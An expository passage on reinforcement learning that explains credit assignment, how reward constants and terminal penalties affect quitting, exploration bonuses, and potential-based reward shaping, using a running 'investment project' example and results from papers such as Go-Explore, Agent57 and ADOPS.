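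Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) tested COCOA more closely in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, using a 50-step task based on deciding in the morning whether to take an umbrella. Only the first action matters, and it determines whether the last reward is +0.02 or −0.02. Every earlier step brings a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12. COCOA learned slowly even when given perfect hindsight probabilities.

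The cause was the reward that arrives immediately after each action. COCOA applies its coefficient only to later rewards and credits the immediate one in full to the action just taken, as REINFORCE does. In the umbrella task, that immediate reward is noise and several times larger than the reward that matters. In the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, the step where the agent picked up the key had no such noise, so the problem was less noticeable. Weighting the immediate reward by hindsight as well made learning much faster. In tasks with noisy rewards, the advantage remained when the agent had to learn the probabilities itself.

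This partly confirms the approach. It supports using rewards instead of states for hindsight, but also shows that a task's details can hide a serious weakness. The correction isn't always an improvement, since Ramesh, He and colleagues constructed a case in which the original COCOA has lower variance. They also found that standard methods with a learned value function are still better when informative rewards come soon after the actions.

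A broader comparison comes from Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, who tested a new method against PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit-assignment methods, including RUDDER, hindsight credit assignment and COCOA. Their method replays an episode with some of the actions replaced and measures how the return changes. It then divides the difference among the actions with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. (These are only some of the published methods. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover the wider field.)

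In their first task, the agent chooses between two branches. In one, its last action, about 100 steps later, earns the reward, while in the other a coin toss decides the reward. Without added noise, several of the earlier methods matched or beat the new one. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches ended with the same observation, so the later states it uses can contain too little information as well as too much. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new method outperformed all the others.

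The second task was a combination lock of up to 25 steps. The correct action brings no reward until the end, while the other action ends the episode with about half the reward for finishing the lock. All the earlier methods had failed by 15 steps, which is shorter than the investment project. The new method kept learning on longer locks, but only when combined with a replay scheme that favoured the important parts of past episodes. It needed fewer episodes, but each one included 16 simulated replays, and it needed no less simulation in total.

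These results are a reason for caution about the earlier methods, but they come from researchers with a competing method, on two small tasks that suit it. They don't include RUDDER's Atari comparison or the 3D tasks used for value transport, so they neither confirm nor refute those gains. Li and colleagues also gave every learner one successful run of the lock at the start, to separate credit assignment from exploration. A learner choosing at random would open a 25-step lock about once in 34 million attempts.

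## Why do agents give up on tasks that cost before they pay?

A credit-assignment method can trace only rewards that the learner has received. In the investment project, the learner must make 20 payments before it receives anything positive, and it can quit at each one. Sometimes quitting is the best choice under the designer's rewards. In other cases finishing is better, but the learner initially estimates that quitting is.

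### Where the designer puts zero

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best choices unchanged in a continuing task, but not always in one that can end. If the constant is $c$, the return of an episode with $L$ steps changes by

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{L-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}$$

or by $cL$ if there is no discount. The best choices still stay the same if every episode has the same fixed length. But if the learner can affect $L$, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

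Finishing the investment project takes 21 steps, so adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward changes its undiscounted total from 10 to $10 + 21c$. If $c$ is below about −0.48, the total is negative and quitting at once is the best choice. Subtracting 0.5 from every step, for example, lowers the total from +10 to −0.5.

Suppose the learner can also wait at any point for a reward of 0, and the designer adds 0.5 to the reward for every step, including waiting. Without a discount or a time limit, waiting forever has an infinite return. At γ = 0.99, its return is 50, while the last step of the project is worth 30.5. Even a learner that has already taken all 20 penalized steps gets a higher return by waiting forever than by collecting the final reward.

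Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, asks whether the sign of a reward could distinguish pleasure from pain. If an agent's lifetime is fixed, adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all positive without changing the agent's behavior, so he finds it absurd that the sign alone could decide this. If the agent can affect its lifetime, it does best to end its life early when rewards are negative and to prolong it when they are positive. Tomasik doubts that this settles the question either, because pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he would die. He thinks the difference between avoiding and seeking is more promising, but admits that an agent balancing a pole could be doing either.

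A designer can also change only the reward for ending an episode. Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei (2020), in *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning*, subtract a fixed penalty whenever an episode ends, because many games give 0 for losing, the same as for an uneventful step. They argue that this doesn't change how policies rank, since every episode ends once. However, their proof doesn't discount the penalty, which is correct only when future rewards aren't discounted either. At γ = 0.95, quitting the investment project at once is better than finishing it if there is no penalty. A penalty above about 3.2 reverses this, because finishing delays the penalty by 20 steps and so reduces its discounted value.

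### Rewards from human trainers

People who reward a program by hand tend to give mostly positive rewards, which can have the same effect as adding a constant to every reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at data from 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill. All but one had given more positive reward than negative, including several whose Tetris programs averaged less than one cleared line per game.

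In a task that ends at a goal, an agent may avoid finishing if some loop of actions leads back to where it started and earns a positive total reward, because it can repeat the loop indefinitely. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. At γ = 1, repeating it forever earns an infinite return, so no goal reward, however large, makes finishing worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, repeating a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50.

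To test this, the researchers recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each trainer taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers pressed one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1. The program learned to predict these rewards and updated its policy fast enough to keep it close to the best one for those predictions, so any failure was mostly due to the objective rather than to slow learning. The researchers randomly assigned each trainer a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and ended training after five visits to the goal or 300 steps.

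Among the 42 trainers they analysed, success declined as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear (p = 0.0006), even though each group had only seven to ten trainers. The least successful agents had received the most positive reward relative to negative. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the learned rewards contained at least one positive circuit, and this was true even of half of those who had given mostly negative reward. (An earlier paper by Knox and Stone, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, puts the share for the same experiment at 66.7% instead of 83.3%.)

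With γ = 0, the agent avoids the problem by considering only the next reward, but the trainer then has to teach it every step. Knox and Stone's better solution was to send the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal and treat the task as continuing, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off future rewards. Across 107 trainers, success was about the same at every γ below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99.

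Agents with the longer horizon were also better at finding another route to the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents at γ = 0.99 still reached the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Those 9 agents had apparently learned something about where the goal was, as well as which moves the trainer rewarded.

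Another way to prevent positive circuits is to make every reward negative, so the agent always gains by finishing sooner. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is good. They later added a pit closer to the start than the water. If every step brings a penalty and falling into the pit ends the episode, the best policy is to go straight to the pit. This is equivalent to quitting the investment project at the start after the designer has subtracted 0.5.

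### Quitting after a single run

A learner can also quit when finishing is best. One example is the original investment project without a discount, with the TD learner from before. The learner's estimates all start at zero and its learning rate is 0.1. This time it is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the learner happens to make all 20 payments on its first run and receives the 30. As in the earlier calculation, its estimate for the first payment still falls to −0.1, while quitting is worth 0, so it quits at the first step of every later run. Because it never makes the first payment again, it never corrects the estimate.

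A little random exploration hardly helps. If the learner picks between two actions at random 10% of the time, it takes the penalized action, which it estimates to be worse, only 5% of the time. The chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about one in $10^{26}$. Choosing every action by coin toss, without learning, would give a chance of about one in a million, so learning has made the final reward much harder to reach.

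A Monte Carlo learner would record +10 after the lucky run and continue. But if its first run ends after three rewards of −1, it records −3, and its estimate too favors quitting next time.

The greedy learner makes the opposite mistake on the mirror task. After one acceptance, its TD estimate for accepting is +0.1, so it accepts again. It does so about 220 times, receiving −30 at the end of each run, before the estimate turns negative.

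### Optimistic starting values

One remedy is to start with estimates that are too high. If every estimate in the investment project starts at 30, the first run lowers the estimate for the first payment only to 29.9. Each update is a weighted average of the old estimate and a target. If all the estimates start at or above their true values, the targets are also at or above those values, so no estimate can fall below its true value. The estimate for the first payment therefore stays above 10, and the learner keeps paying while the effect of the payoff moves back to the start.

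The drawback of optimism is that the learner also keeps trying bad options until experience lowers its estimates of them. Knox and Stone considered optimism for their agents but warned that too much of it would frustrate trainers, because the agent would spend a long time repeating actions the trainer had already punished.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) showed that subtracting a constant from every reward makes a neural network's starting estimates more optimistic. Those estimates usually start near zero. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers every true value by 50, so a starting estimate of zero becomes 50 more optimistic. As the learner tries actions, the negative rewards lower their estimates, while untried actions keep their high ones. Adding a constant instead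 makes untried actions look bad.

This fits another of Knox and Stone's results. When their agent mainly updated states near its current position, it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 when it updated all states evenly. They suspect the agent was slower because mostly positive reward, combined with starting estimates of zero, made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones.

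Sun and colleagues tested the negative shift on four grid-navigation tasks and on MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to get over a hill. DQN, the neural-network form of TD learning, explored better when the researchers subtracted 0.5 from every reward. In another test, where learners had only recorded data and couldn't check what untried actions would do, a positive shift helped and a negative one hurt, as the theory predicts. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

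The proof that the shift leaves the best policy unchanged uses $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it assumes an endless task. If an episode ends only at the goal, as in MountainCar, a negative constant favours reaching the goal sooner, which is usually what the designer wants. In the investment project, the same shift of −0.5 makes quitting the best policy. The shift makes the learner more willing to try the project at first, but as its estimates become more accurate, they favour quitting more strongly. Raising the starting estimates directly doesn't have this side effect.

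### Exploration bonuses and returning to old states

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching states that the learner has rarely visited. If each new state in the investment project earns a bonus of 2, every payment initially brings a net reward of +1. The bonus fades as the states become familiar. With one-step TD, the payoff takes many runs to affect the estimate at the start, so if the bonus fades too early, that estimate can turn negative first.

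Sun and colleagues point out another limitation: a learner has to visit a new state before it can receive the bonus, whereas optimistic estimates make an untried action attractive in advance. In their experiments, a common form of the bonus, which is always positive, made DQN explore worse than it did without one. The bonus acted like a positive shift when training began. After they moved it below zero, DQN did better with the bonus than without it.

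In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggest two more reasons why bonuses fail. They call the first detachment. Suppose a learner explores half of one maze, switches to another by chance and uses up the bonuses there. The path back to the unexplored half of the first maze no longer has any bonuses, and the network may have forgotten the way.

The other problem, derailment, is that the learner keeps taking random actions while trying to get back to a promising state. In the investment project, a learner that has already learned to pay but acts at random 10% of the time makes all 20 payments in only 36% of its runs. With 200 payments, it would succeed about once in 28,000 runs.

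Go-Explore addresses both problems by keeping an archive of the states it has reached and how it reached them. It picks a state, returns there without any random actions, and then explores. It adds any new states to the archive and repeats the process. In the investment project, an agent that always returned to the furthest state and tossed a coin there would reach the payoff after about 40 tosses on average. Because Go-Explore keeps states for being new, a run of negative rewards doesn't stop the search.

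The easiest way to return to a state is to reset a simulator to it, but real environments can rarely be reset this way. In a second phase, Go-Explore trains a neural network to imitate the best trajectories under random disturbances, so that the final policy doesn't depend on resets. Researchers disagree about whether methods that use resets in training can be fairly compared with methods that don't.

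### Pitfall!

In the Atari game *Pitfall!*, a character runs through a jungle looking for treasure. The game has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions bring small negative ones. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, standard learning algorithms respond by keeping the character still or moving it back and forth near the start, for a score of about 0. None of these algorithms had scored above zero, even after up to 22 billion frames of play. As of 2019, no algorithm with an exploration bonus had done so either when tested with random disturbances and without human demonstrations.

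Ecoffet and colleagues call such rewards deceptive and give a more practical example. A designer who wants a robot to find survivors after a disaster might also penalise damage to the robot. Early exploration is much more likely to damage the robot than to find anyone, so the robot can learn from this sensible-looking penalty not to search.

Go-Explore achieved a mean score of 59,494 on *Pitfall!* and a best score of 107,363, close to the maximum of 112,000. To get these scores, the researchers gave the search the character's position and room number, which they extracted from the screen. The final network played from the screen image alone. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), improved greatly on earlier results for *Pitfall!* and outperformed humans on every Atari game that algorithms hadn't yet solved by the usual standard.

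Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented *Agent57*, the first learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It uses a novelty bonus, but estimates the value of the bonus and the value of the game's own rewards with separate networks, since the two can differ greatly in size and frequency. It also learns 32 policies at once, ranging from very exploratory to purely score-seeking. A simple selection program picks one at the start of each episode, based on which have recently achieved the highest undiscounted scores. The human baseline is a modest standard, though, and the paper notes that it may underestimate what people can do.

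### Skiing

The player in *Skiing* has to go downhill as fast as possible and pass between pairs of flags. Each missed gate adds a penalty of five seconds, but the game applies all these penalties at the end. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), the player also receives a small negative reward on every step for the time that has passed. (Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe the whole reward as arriving at the end.)

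A low discount factor does more damage here than hiding the final penalty from early decisions. If each step costs $c$ and the final penalty is $P$, postponing the finish by one step costs $c$ and reduces the penalty's discounted value by $(1-\gamma)P$. Delay is therefore worthwhile whenever

$$P > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, the agent gains by delaying any penalty more than 100 times the cost of a step. It therefore skis slowly, which lengthens the episode, and learning from the final penalty then requires an even higher γ. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* describes this feedback and recommends a γ of at least about 0.998, which corresponds to a horizon of 500 steps.

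The size of the rewards also matters. Rainbow, the Atari program from the hyperbolic discounting experiments, clips every reward to a narrow range to keep training stable, so a large final penalty counts no more than the penalty for an ordinary step. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022) notes that Rainbow can't learn *Skiing* for this reason.

Agent57 handles the delay by giving its policies discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the selection program can move to a horizon of up to 10,000 steps if that raises the score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also trained the network on longer stretches of play. These changes were enough to beat the human baseline on *Skiing*, but Agent57's best run needed 43.5 billion steps to do it, according to *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021).

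The amount of computation Agent57 needed may have had more to do with the agent than with the game. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* reports a higher score on *Skiing* with less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation, using a modified DQN designed to keep its training from diverging. The result covers one game and comes from the method's inventors, but it suggests that a long horizon and stable training may be enough for *Skiing*, without a special method for assigning credit.

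Later agents have also needed less training on other games with late rewards. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent, MEME, scored 262 in *Bowling* after 200 million frames, compared with 240 for Agent57 after 90 billion.

Some designers have tried to avoid the delay in *Skiing* by adding their own rewards. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) added a reward based on the player's horizontal distance to the next two flags, to encourage the agent to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so the researchers also had to reward speed.

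## Can reward shaping bring a late payoff forward without changing the best behaviour?

The skiing agent that stopped between the flags was maximising a reward that its designers had added to the game. Reward shaping is the general name for such additions. They give the learner something to learn from before a late reward arrives, but they can also change which behaviour is best. (Process rewards for language models, which score the steps of a solution as well as the final answer, serve a similar purpose.)

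In a well-known early failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

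Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states with a goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. The designer then adds 3 for every step towards the goal, so a step forward gives +2 and a step back still gives −1. Going back and forth is therefore another positive circuit. It earns 1 per round trip, and repeating it forever earns more than reaching the goal.

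The repair is to subtract 3 for every step back. A round trip then costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the ordinary reward plus

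$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the task's own discount factor. Under a condition on how episodes end, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, discounting each one as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1})-\Phi(S_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(S_T)-\Phi(S_0)$$

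The potentials of all states between the first and last cancel, because the learner gains each one on entering the state and loses the same discounted amount on leaving. If the final potential is 0, shaping changes the return by $-\Phi(S_0)$. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the final term shrinks to 0, so the return changes by the same amount.

The learner can't affect the potential of the state it starts from, so shaping lowers every policy's return from that state by the same amount. The argument works from any state, which gives

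$$q'_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

for the action values with shaping. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters in practice because training rarely ends at an exact optimum.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. This matters to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment's transitions and rewards, but other additions can be harmless in a particular environment. For example, raising the payoff of the investment project from 30 to 35 isn't potential-based, since it makes finishing more valuable compared with quitting, but finishing was already the best choice. The same extra 5 would change the best choice from quitting to finishing in a project that lost 3 overall.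 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### Why the final potential must be zero

The condition on endings is easy to break by accident. Every terminal state needs a potential of 0, and so does the last state of a training episode that the designer cuts off at a time limit. Otherwise, the final state's potential stays in the learner's total reward instead of cancelling out. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) attributes this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ.

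Suppose the designer of the investment project sets the potential to twice the number of payments made, with γ = 1. Each payment now brings −1 + 2 = +1. Quitting after 19 payments should subtract 38, which leaves the correct total of −19. But if the program still stores the payment count after the learner quits, the potential stays at 38 and quitting returns +19. If the program does reset the count when the project is finished, finishing still returns +10. The best policy is then to make 19 payments and quit just before the last one, which was the worst possible outcome in the original task.

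With a discount, giving all endings the same potential isn't enough either, because the learner receives the final potential sooner in a short episode. At γ = 0.97, finishing the project is worth about +1.1, which is better than quitting. But if every ending has a potential of 5, quitting at once gains 4.85 and finishing gains only 2.6, so quitting becomes better.

### A perfect potential for the investment project

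Without a discount, the true value of the project after $i$ payments is $10+i$. Suppose the designer uses this value as the potential and sets the potential to 0 once the project ends.

| Action | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a payment after $i$ earlier ones | −1 | $(11+i)-(10+i)=+1$ | 0 |
| Collecting the payoff | +30 | $0-30=-30$ | 0 |
| Quitting after $i$ payments | 0 | $0-(10+i)$ | $-(10+i)$ |

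Every correct step earns 0, and the late payoff has become an immediate penalty for quitting that grows with each payment. Even a learner that considers only the next reward would now finish the project. Finishing earns a total of 0 and quitting at the start earns −10, so finishing is still better by 10.

The same potential brings a late harm forward. In the mirror task, declining is worth 0. Accepting first brings +1, and the remaining rewards, 19 more of +1 and then −30, total −11. With shaping, the learner therefore receives 1 − 11 − 0 = −10 as soon as it accepts, and 0 at every later step.

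This works in any task. If the potential is the value of each state under the best policy, the average shaped reward of an action equals its advantage under that policy, which is 0 for the best actions and negative for the rest. (RUDDER, which learned faster than several kinds of shaping in its inventors' tests, also pays out changes in the expected return.)

A designer who knows these values has already solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made one for a square grid in which each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in a random direction 20% of the time. They assumed that an average step brought the agent about 0.8 squares closer to the goal, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tested half of that potential. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags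 in order before going to the goal. For that potential, they assumed that each of the five legs took a fifth of the total time and that the agent was halfway through its current leg.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that shaping made training on such grids much more efficient. Distance is a good guide to value on an open grid, but many other tasks have no guide that simple.

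A bad potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it harder to find. If the potential of the investment project is minus the number of payments made, each payment brings a reward of −2 and quitting after $i$ payments brings an immediate $+i$. The totals are still correct, since the learner recovers the extra penalties when it collects the payoff, but until then the rewards favour quitting more strongly than the original ones did. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the damage from a bad potential as limited, because the optimum doesn't move. A learner with a fixed training budget may still run out of training before finding it.

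### Shaping and starting estimates

Shaping has exactly the same effect on a TD learner as changing its starting estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that use Q-learning, a TD method that estimates the value of each action in each state. One starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward, while the other starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives no shaping reward.

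The first learner's TD error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

If the second learner's estimates are $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$, its error is

$$\delta' = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\bigr] = \delta$$

The two learners' estimates start out differing by exactly Φ, and they still differ by Φ after any shared experience because the two errors are equal. Since Φ is the same for every action in a state, both learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided those probabilities depend only on differences between the actions' estimates. This is true of the greedy rule and of the usual ways to add random exploration. Wiewiora extends the result to other TD methods and to eligibility traces.

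A designer who stores a separate estimate for every state can therefore skip the shaping rewards and set the starting values instead. Setting starting values state by state is much harder with a neural network, so a shaping reward may be more practical.

The equivalence also explains why a learner can fail with a good potential. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent must reach a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while with optimistic estimates in an environment without randomness, it grows only polynomially. A potential that is too low has the same effect as starting estimates that are too low.

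In the investment project, using the perfect potential with starting estimates of 0 corresponds to starting at $10+i$ without shaping. The greedy learner that earlier gave up after one lucky run now fails at most once for each of the 20 payments, and then always finishes. The estimate for paying stays at 0. The estimate for quitting also starts at 0, but it drops below 0 the first time the learner quits in a given state, so the learner never quits there again.

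Starting the estimates at 0 matters. Müller and Kudenko used the true values as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid and varied the starting estimates. With estimates of +1 or −1, the agent didn't learn the task within 100,000 steps, even though the potential was perfect. At +1, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the estimates fall far enough to show which is best. At −1, a bad action with a penalty smaller than 1 can look better than every action the agent hasn't tried, so the agent keeps repeating it.

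Starting at 0 worked quickly but took a long time to become reliable, because actions that the agent had never tried looked as good as the correct ones. Müller and Kudenko argue that the ideal starting value lies slightly below 0. (They give the value in their successful run as 0.01, although their argument calls for a negative number.)

### Adding a constant to the potential

With a neural network, the designer can't easily choose the starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko therefore adjust the potential to fit whatever estimates the learner starts with. Suppose all estimates start at $Q_0$. The first update for an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward satisfies

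$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

A useful potential should satisfy this condition for steps towards better states and no others. If every step gives a reward of −1, the estimates start at 0 and the potential ranges from 0 to 1, no step can satisfy it. The learner then lowers its estimates for good and bad steps alike, and the potential gives it little early guidance.

The remedy is to subtract the same number from every potential except those of terminal states:

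$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

This adds $b$ to every reward before the last step. The best choice is $b=(1-\gamma)Q_0-r$. In the example, $b$ is 1, which cancels the penalty for each step. At γ = 0.95, this choice lowers the potentials by 20. Since the terminal potential must stay at 0, the learner receives an extra reward of 20 when the episode ends.

The shift changes neither the order of the states nor the best policy, but it had a large effect in the experiments. Müller and Kudenko first tested it on a grid with a potential that measured the distance to the goal. In the version with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting estimate, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

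In the version where every step gave a reward of −1, again only one shift helped, but its five runs varied widely, with some learning very quickly and others not at all. This happened because agents received the extra reward at the end of an episode even when they had run out of time after 250 steps, so some kept returning to the square where time had run out before. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the best policy and not how an agent learns it.

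They also trained DQN on two standard control tasks, running each setting ten times. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and gets a reward of +1 per step, shifts of 0 or below helped it learn faster and better than without shaping. Positive shifts kept its performance close to zero. In MountainCar, each step gave a reward of -1 and the potential was the car's speed. Only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and the best policies came from a shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty. The theory therefore predicted the right direction in both tasks, but the exact value hardly mattered in Cart Pole.

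The same analysis corrects the constant shift by Sun and colleagues, which made quitting the best policy in the investment project. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding $c$ to every reward corresponds to using a constant potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$, except that Sun and colleagues don't remove the potential when an episode ends. At γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.5 corresponds to a potential of 50. If the designer subtracts 50 on the last step instead of 0.5, finishing and quitting both lose exactly 50 in discounted return. The learner keeps its optimistic estimates, and finishing is still the best choice.

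Discounting causes another problem that no constant shift can fully remove. Staying in a state with a positive potential gives a shaping reward of $-(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$, and a small enough improvement also gives a negative shaping reward. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, the shaping reward is negative for any increase in potential below about 0.005. If the potential grows exponentially with progress and the constant shift is chosen correctly, the smallest gain in progress that earns a positive shaping reward is the same in every state. Müller and Kudenko used such a potential in all their main experiments.

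### Using the learner's own estimates

Since the ideal potential is the true value of each state, a learner could use its current estimate of that value and improve the potential as it learns. Adamczyk and colleagues do this by setting

$$\Phi(s) = \eta\,\max_a Q(s,a)$$

where η is a number that the designer chooses. No fixed potential would produce the same updates. The estimates settle at $1/(1+\eta)$ of their usual size, with the same best action in every state.

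The proof covers values of η between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In the experiments on 40 Atari games at this γ, the best overall value of η was about 2, roughly 400 times the limit, so the theorem explains little about why the method worked there. On a small grid, the best value was also above the proven limit, at about three times as high, and it reduced the number of sweeps to convergence by roughly 20%.

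Adamczyk and colleagues trained DQN on the Atari games for 10 million steps, with six positive values of η and without shaping, with five runs each. The median score rose from about 45% to 60% of the human level. With the best η for each game, the score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in 5, but it fell in 6. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit, because the best of six noisy averages will often beat the baseline by luck. They also found an improvement on a pendulum swing-up task, with 20 runs per setting.

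The method is less clearly useful for delay. For one-step TD learning of state values, Adamczyk and colleagues show that it is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1+\eta$ and dividing all rewards by the same number. In the investment project, the payoff would therefore still move back only one state per run. The equivalence is looser for methods like DQN because their updates contain an extra term. In either case, the potential contains only what the learner has already estimated, so it can't guide the learner to a payoff it has never reached.

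### Exploration bonuses that depend on the action

An exploration bonus can guide an agent towards unfamiliar states, but it may also change which policy is best. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, agents that use random network distillation, a common novelty bonus, tend to seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested existing ways to keep such a bonus from changing the best behaviour. One method subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, so that they cancel as potentials do. With a discount, the amount subtracted has to grow with the delay. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps means subtracting about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but still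 significantly worse than using the plain bonus. A third method reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training, and the agents' scores fell as it disappeared.

Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would alter the choice of action. It keeps separate value estimates for the game's rewards (subscript $E$) and the bonuses (subscript $I$). For a bonus $F$, it calculates how far the action's combined value falls short of the state's combined value:

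$$\Omega = \bigl[V_E(s)+V_I(s)\bigr]-\bigl[Q_E(s,a)+F+\gamma V_I(s')\bigr]$$

If an action is worse than average by the game's rewards alone, the method lowers the bonus until the combined value is also below average. If the action is at least as good as average, the method raises the bonus until the combined value is at least average. If the combined value already agrees with the game's rewards in this way, the method leaves the bonus alone.

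Suppose a learner in the investment project has made five payments, and quitting would lead to a new screen with a bonus of 40. Under the best policy, continuing is worth 15 and quitting 0, so the bonus makes quitting look better. The method lowers the bonus to just under 15. Potential-based shaping can't make this correction, because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

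In practice, the method has to use estimates for the current policy, because the values under the best policy are unknown. This is risky in a task where penalties come before the reward. Under the coin-tossing policy, the first penalised action is worth about −2, while the state is worth about −1 on average. The method therefore treats that action as bad and would lower any novelty bonus large enough to make it attractive.

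The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policy assumes that training doesn't end at a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Always quitting can be improved this way, but only at the choice after 19 payments, where one more payment leads to the reward of 30. A learner that always quits almost never reaches that choice, so it might not discover the improvement.

Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 20 runs for most of them. Three versions of ADOPS scored much higher than the method that phases out the bonus. The best version, which introduced its corrections gradually because early value estimates are poor, also did better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038). This is fairly weak evidence of an advantage, since they tested several versions on only one game. The failure of end-of-episode repayment is easier to generalise because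 it follows from the arithmetic of discounting.

### Potentials from images

A designer can also obtain a potential from a vision-language model, a program trained on both pictures and text. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give the model a short description of the goal and pairs of images from the agent's own experience. The model labels which image is closer to the goal, or gives no preference. From these labels, a second network learns to score single images, usually scoring the preferred image higher, and this score becomes the potential.

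An earlier method used a score of this kind as the reward itself, so errors in the labels changed the agent's goal. When the score is used as a potential instead, these errors can slow learning but can't change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko therefore used smaller and cheaper models, even though their labels were less accurate.

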